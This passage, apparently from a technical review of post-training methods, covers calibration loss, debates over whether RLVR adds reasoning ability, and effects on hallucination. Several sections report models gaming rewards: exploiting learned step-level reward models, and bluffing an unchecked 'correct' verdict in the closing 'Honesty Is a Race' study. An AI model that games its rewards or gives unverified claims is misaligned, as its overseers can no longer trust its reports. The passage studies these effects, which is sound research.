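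Some of the gain could be specific to the way claims were checked, because the training reward and the test both count claims that Wikipedia supports. The errors the checker found also had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with those that people found. Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions did not consistently improve. The base model, given a few example biographies, still scored 53.1, though its biographies were much shorter. FLAME reduced the loss of accuracy from post-training but did not eliminate it. A later section describes methods that develop the idea further by aiming at factual accuracy more directly.

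### Confidence

Preference training can change a model's confidence both in its token probabilities and in what it writes.

The best-known measurement of calibration in token probabilities is again from GPT-4. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic test, and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

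A reward can make a model overconfident even while it makes its answers more accurate. Consider questions with two possible answers, where a calibrated model gives its first choice a probability of 70% and that choice is right 70% of the time. Suppose the reward model has no extra information about which answer is right and scores the first choice only 0.24 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the first choice rises to 96%. That choice is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now badly overconfident. But sampled answers are right more often, 68.5% of the time instead of 58%, because the model seldom picks its second choice.

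*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF generally damage calibration, even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work that calls the underlying process "preference collapse", in which optimization concentrates probability on one answer and neglects others that may be correct.

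Some of the calibration lost in this way can be recovered. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared preference-trained versions of four open models with recalibrated ones. Of the versions plotted for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the DPO versions had the worst calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved their calibration without retraining. In the two-answer example, a constant of 3.8 would bring 96% back to 70%. A single constant works well only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. For these two models, the paper reports better results from a fine-tuning method that takes calibration into account.

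How confident a model sounds depends on what raters reward. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reward models used for PPO often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains the language model to sound sure. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. A model that hedges about everything is no better calibrated than one that never hedges, because its hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong.

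The 2026 work on overconfidence also found a cause unrelated to either reward. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer. Changing how the model is asked can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining.

The damage is neither universal nor specific to preferences. On questions from US medical licensing exams, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, similarly confident answers were right only 55% of the time. (The comparison is between two models, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.)

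Training on checkable answers can also make models overconfident. A standard measure is expected calibration error, which groups $N$ answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models from several families on mathematics. It found errors above 0.3 throughout, mainly from overconfidence, and RLVR raised confidence further. An error of 0.3 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average.

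*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that during training with GRPO, accuracy improved but the model became worse at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Temperature scaling does little to fix this, because it changes how confident the answers are but largely preserves their ranking by confidence.

### Reasoning

The GPT-4 report also compares exam performance before and after RLHF. OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The prompts included worked examples, and both models wrote an explanation before choosing an option, so the test allowed for some reasoning. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

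That near-tie hides larger changes in both directions. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. These are the results for the exams that depend most on mathematics or logic:

| Exam | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
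| AMC 10 (competition mathematics) | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% |

Four of the seven scores rose and three fell, and many of the changes amount to only a few questions. The AMC papers have 25 questions each, for example, so the rise from 20% to 32% is three more right answers. OpenAI concludes that the model's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining, and these figures are consistent with that. They don't rule out an effect on longer reasoning, because the comparison left out free-response questions, where the base model would have been at a disadvantage for other reasons.

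With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT's score on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, fell from 35.9 after SFT to 27.8 after RLHF. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training recovered most of the loss, so the score probably fell because the model drifted away from the test's format and subject matter, not because the reward favored bad arithmetic.

If raters judge a solution mainly by its answer and how well it reads, the average effect should be small, because rewarding sound and flawed derivations equally leaves their ratio unchanged. The FLAME experiments also fit this explanation, since adding preferences about facts barely changed the model's score on grade-school mathematics (58.2%, against 59.3% for the standard recipe).

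Preferences that track the quality of reasoning can improve calibration and, in some models, accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) had a model write several chains of thought for each problem and, without human judgments, ranked them by how strongly its token probabilities favored its chosen answer over the alternatives. Training on these rankings improved calibration on arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy, and models that had been poorly calibrated improved substantially on both measures. The method depends on the model's confidence already being informative. If a model is confidently wrong, the rankings would favor its error, and training would amplify that bias as it would any other.

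## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds to reasoning

A reward based on human preferences can favor a wrong answer because raters miss errors and respond to style. A program that compares the final answer with the known solution catches every wrong answer, however confident or well written. Stronger optimization against the program's reward therefore favors correct answers more, instead of amplifying raters' biases.

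*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes such checks in practice. A mathematics answer scores 1 if it passes either of two comparison programs, and 0 if it is wrong or badly formatted. Code scores the fraction of tests it passes, or 0 if it doesn't compile or runs for more than five seconds. A program can test a logic puzzle solution against the rules, so it can accept any valid solution. In formal logic, a proof checker verifies every step.

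Rewards based on checking answers are reliable only if the reference answers are correct. NVIDIA's team began with 274,000 science problems that a program had extracted from documents, and kept 25,000. They dropped problems without a usable solution and those where GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's answer disagreed with the reference. The second filter may also have removed sound problems that were too hard for DeepSeek-R1. The team's report goes too far in claiming that such rewards correspond directly to correct reasoning, because outside formal proofs the program checks only the final answer.

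### One step of GRPO

GRPO compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are correct. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each answer its advantage, which is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The weights then move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

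where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$. This makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. This division increases the effect of rare successes on the training update.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage, correct / wrong | After division, correct / wrong |
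|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the sum above is also 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of at least one success in eight tries is 57% if each try succeeds 10% of the time, 8% at a success rate of 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's reach provide no signal. These problems can still come within reach if practice on easier ones raises the model's success rate on them.

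### More ability or more reliability

Because GRPO reinforces answers the model has already produced, researchers disagree about whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Pass@k can distinguish these effects. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

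Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and mathematics with images showed similar trends, though most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models.

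In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems | 821 held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
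| 450 steps | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

On the held-out problems, the final drop in pass@256 amounts to about 43 problems. The evidence from MATH500 is much weaker, because the final gap there is four problems and the trained model was ahead at step 150.

Yue and colleagues also found that, with repeated sampling, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Switching between six reinforcement learning algorithms made little difference, but distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that current RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's.

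*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives further evidence for this view. It includes a test on 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts per problem. In another run, though, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%. This was a modest gain in reasoning on top of a larger gain in formatting.

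The dispute depends partly on what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every finite text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any solution. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it will probably succeed at $k = 1{,}024$, but someone who asks once will rarely get a solution. Raising that rate to 90% is a large practical gain, even if it doesn't count as a new ability when measured by pass@k at large $k$.

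### Longer training

One reply is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a training method from NVIDIA, runs reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Its 2025 paper reported that the trained model solved problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* describes a run of this kind, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Long runs tend to stall, either because the model's answers become too alike or because the KL penalty holds it close to its starting point. NVIDIA's team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

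In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Random sampling variation would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain this imbalance.

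The results for individual puzzles differ:

- On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them.
- On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On three other tasks, including a different graph-coloring task, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts.

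Longer training can therefore extend what a model solves in practice, but in these tests the losses were larger than the gains. Training on mathematics doesn't always cause such a loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, the variant of GRPO. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

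### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from that range would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues knew of this risk, so they read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. At least one chain of thought was correct for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems and 5 of the 6 AIME 2024 problems.

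However, even careful readers can miss errors. One AIME problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all of four given items. In a solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain of thought several times.

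On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The result covers one pair of models and depends on a fallible judge, though the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. It weakens the claim that base models already contain the same reasoning, at least for hard competition problems.

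They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.41. The average advantage (reward minus the mean) is +0.49 for sound solutions and −0.21 for flawed ones, so training favors sound reasoning on average. But a flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same +0.59 as a sound one that does. If a shortcut reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning, training does not favor sound reasoning over the shortcut. In their training run, accuracy on easy problems approached 100%, but a substantial share of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

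### New combinations of skills

Researchers cannot search a large model's pretraining data for every method it might have learned, so some use artificial tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a model that had learned individual functions for transforming strings. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply combinations of these functions it had not seen, including chains longer than any in that training. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this.

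In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, which let them check every step. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time didn't fit within that limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts that its pretraining had not included, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

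The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although its training had covered only easier ones. In a similar test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, while its starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts.

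Imitating successful answers worked less well, and the eight-answer example shows why. Suppose an invalid step occurs in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. Training only on the correct answers reinforces that step. In GRPO, the step's total advantage is 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5, so the model learns to avoid it. But if the step occurs in both correct answers and only two wrong ones, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1, and GRPO reinforces it too.

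In other experiments, models had much more trouble combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for a model to solve combined tasks.

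That explains part of the disagreement, because OMEGA's training contained no problems that needed both skills. It doesn't explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which did train on combined problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier SFT data had included two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Perhaps the model almost never completed a chain, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Hu and colleagues conclude from other studies that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when SFT has supplied the basic skills, but *Select and Improve* suggests that those skills are not always enough.

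If the obstacle is a lack of successes, a few worked examples should help. Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The teacher supplied new information, so the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone.

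### Whether the written reasoning supports the answer

A model's written reasoning can fail to support its answer in ways that neither the reward nor a check for errors would reveal. The answer may be determined before the model writes any reasoning, or the text may be too vague for anyone to follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

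To measure causal importance, they cut the chain of thought off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability with the full chain, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score of zero means the written reasoning made no difference to the answer.

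For the second measure, sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain of thought and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same result. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On one task that required a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate results.

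On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore partly reflect puzzles that the model could solve without writing out its reasoning. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the chain of thought an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer.

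Changes to training reduced both problems. On eight tasks with very low scores, the researchers applied SFT on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed the copied text.

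### Rewards for individual steps

A more direct remedy is to reward each step. The best-known early test was OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, this model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems. A reward model trained only on final answers reached 72.4%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.6%. The researchers tested the reward model only on selecting solutions and did not use it to train the model that wrote them.

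Training against step scores turned out to be harder. When DeepSeek developed R1 in 2025, it tried step-level reward models but abandoned them because steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and because a model under training could learn to exploit the reward model. Checkable answers were meant to avoid that weakness, and a learned step-level reward brings it back. An outcome reward is harder to exploit but doesn't check the steps. A formal proof checker avoids both problems, but only for proofs written in a formal language.

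### Mathematics in late 2026

The models in these pass@k comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the limits of the strongest systems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

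Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) says that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. In other cases people did less. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) explains that many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this hypothesis, so their conclusions are now unsupported.

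These proofs don't settle whether RLVR adds ability, because they don't separate its contribution from those of pretraining, scale, human guidance and long searches with a proof checker. But they do show that the pass@k ceiling of a 7-billion-parameter model is not a limit on what trained systems can work out. Lean checks only the proof, so passing the check does not establish that the model's informal chain of thought shows how it found that proof.

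## How training for reasoning changes factual accuracy

RLVR on mathematics doesn't test whether a model remembers facts such as a person's birthday, but it can still change how the model answers factual questions. A longer chain of thought may help the model recall a fact or rule out a wrong one. But every training problem has a solution, and a model that has learned to always give one may guess when it doesn't know a fact.

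### Problems that have no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both received 0, so guessing never scored lower than abstaining.

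The next test gave the models problems without a definite answer. In one, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem said the integers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, the integers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

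Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of human-labeled unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 0% or 1% after training.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows results after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

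| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, grade-school mathematics | Accuracy, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

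Three of the models learned to abstain. Although the added problems were all mathematical, these models also abstained on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

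Accuracy in mathematics fell slightly on easy problems and more on the competition set, though that set has only 40 problems. Faulty training data may explain part of the drop. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and a manual check found that about 13% of its changes had not worked. When a problem still had an answer, training penalized the model for finding it. Accuracy fell further with larger shares of unanswerable problems. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy in mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

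### Conflicting results on recall

Two other studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether training for reasoning makes models hallucinate more. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that it greatly increased hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced hallucination if developers used SFT on worked reasoning and then RLVR, but increased it if they used only one of the two.

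Both studies compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which did not have R1's long reasoning training. Yao and colleagues ran the first two tests in the table, and Li and Ng ran the other three.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer short questions about obscure facts | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite misconceptions | 53.0% | 45.2% |
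| HalluQA | The same kind of task, for Chinese models | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA | Say which of two answers is correct | 70.6% | 51.8% |

Differences in scoring could explain some of the disagreement. SimpleQA accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, while TruthfulQA counts it as truthful. If R1 had merely become more willing to guess, as Song and colleagues' models did, its SimpleQA score would rise and its TruthfulQA score would fall. Neither study reports how often the two models abstained, so this explanation is speculative.

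That wouldn't explain the drop on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing should score about 50%. Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. The test is harder to interpret for smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%, far below chance, so it probably often gave replies the grader could not match to either answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training, also scored below chance, at 38.4%.

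Li and Ng found large losses in every distilled model they tested, and Yao and colleagues found lower average accuracy in all five of theirs. The table shows some of Yao and colleagues' results, with the model from before reasoning training listed first.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RLVR | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RLVR only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
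| RLVR only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RLVR only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Distillation from R1 | Llama-3.3-70B → distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | Llama-3.1-8B → distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Some of these losses are failures to finish an answer. Yao and colleagues found that in about 15% of its wrong TriviaQA answers, DeepMath-Zero repeated one flawed line of thought until it ran out of space. In about 4%, it reached one answer in its chain of thought and then gave another. Together, these faults could explain at most 12 of the 20 points it lost. Neither gives the user a correct answer, but the endless repetition at least doesn't present a false answer with confidence.

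Only DeepMath-Zero lost accuracy on TriviaQA, even though the average change in its weights was nearly 300 times smaller than in GLM-4-Z1-32B's, so the loss does not look like wholesale forgetting. DeepMath-Zero also became less well calibrated, with its expected calibration error rising from 0.114 to 0.156. Yao and colleagues argue that such models also lose internal information about whether they can answer a question. Their evidence is unusable as printed, because nine of the ten scores in their test of the models' internal states are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores.

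Li and Ng offer a theory of why outcome rewards might cause hallucination. When a model rarely succeeds, the training signal is erratic. At a success rate of 1%, the standard deviation of an update is about ten times its average. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find one that works, and if it settles on a wrong answer with full confidence, it gets no signal to change. The theory describes how training can go badly on the problems it includes, but doesn't explain why practice in mathematics would make a model forget or misstate a historical fact it previously got right.

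The full-pipeline results are also weaker evidence about training than they look. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same finished model with its reasoning mode on and off, which measures the benefit of thinking before answering. V3 is an imperfect baseline for R1 because it had its own post-training and was not R1's starting point. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves and that a stricter comparison would have to control for the data and the number of training steps.

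### When a reward pays for an unchecked claim

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used controlled experiments to study how a model's claims are affected by rewards that give credit for one verdict without checking it. In one task, a model reads a short Python program and says whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program on that input. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because the program may still fail on an untested input.

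The reward pays $b$ for "correct" without checking, $r$ for "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug, and 0 for "buggy" with an input that doesn't. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns $b$. The honest verdict is an attempt that earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. GRPO favors the answer with the higher average reward, so it should favor honesty when

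$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, $p$ was 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With $b = 0.3$, the honest verdict has the higher expected reward if $r$ is above 0.41.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. They measured honesty as the share of relevant cases in which the model gave the honest verdict, and counted a run as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, although three runs on code had not fully recovered when training ended. The table shows results for the coding model, which identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones before reinforcement learning.

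| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs identified, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct programs identified, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

#### The early dip

At a ratio of 1.25 honesty should pay from the start, but the model first stopped reporting bugs altogether. The cause is the other half of the training data, the correct programs. For these, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs. The condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore stricter:

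$$\tilde{p}\,r - b \;>\; s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

The left side is the extra reward for giving an honest verdict instead of bluffing on buggy programs, and the right side is the incentive created by the correct programs.

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how much the model's verdicts vary on buggy and correct programs, respectively. If the model answers "buggy" with probability $h$, a program adds $h(1-h)$, which is zero once the model always gives the same verdict. The reward for a wrong verdict on a correct program is $c$ lower than for a right one. $s$ compares how strongly an update on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones with how strongly an update on other buggy programs changes it.

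For both code models, the condition at the start of training is a $pr/b$ of about 2.1, so honesty falls at first in a run at 1.25. As the model's answers on the correct programs settle, $W_o$ shrinks, those programs influence training less, and training begins to favor honesty. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model only on buggy programs at the same ratio, the initial dip disappeared, and the model identified 92% of the buggy programs by step 10. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy.

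#### The race below the threshold

On the logic puzzles, the model says whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "it follows" earns a reward of $b$ even without a valid proof, while "it doesn't follow" earns $r$ only with a complete list of what does follow. If honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, their average reward is $pr$. Runs that started with $pr$ slightly below $b$ sometimes recovered. Bluffing earns a higher reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer, but practice makes the remaining attempts more successful. If $pr$ rises above $b$ before honest attempts disappear, they become more common again.

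For puzzles with two-step proofs, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 recovered, including one that had fallen to 6% honest, and they ended between 68% and 85% honest. Their success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which brought the ratio to 1.06 or slightly more. At 0.93, one of two runs recovered, and at 0.80 none did. A control rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed.

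The collapsed models still encoded the difference between true and false, although training had changed their answers. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, and on the two-step puzzles it could still separate true cases from false ones in all ten collapsed models.

#### Paying too much

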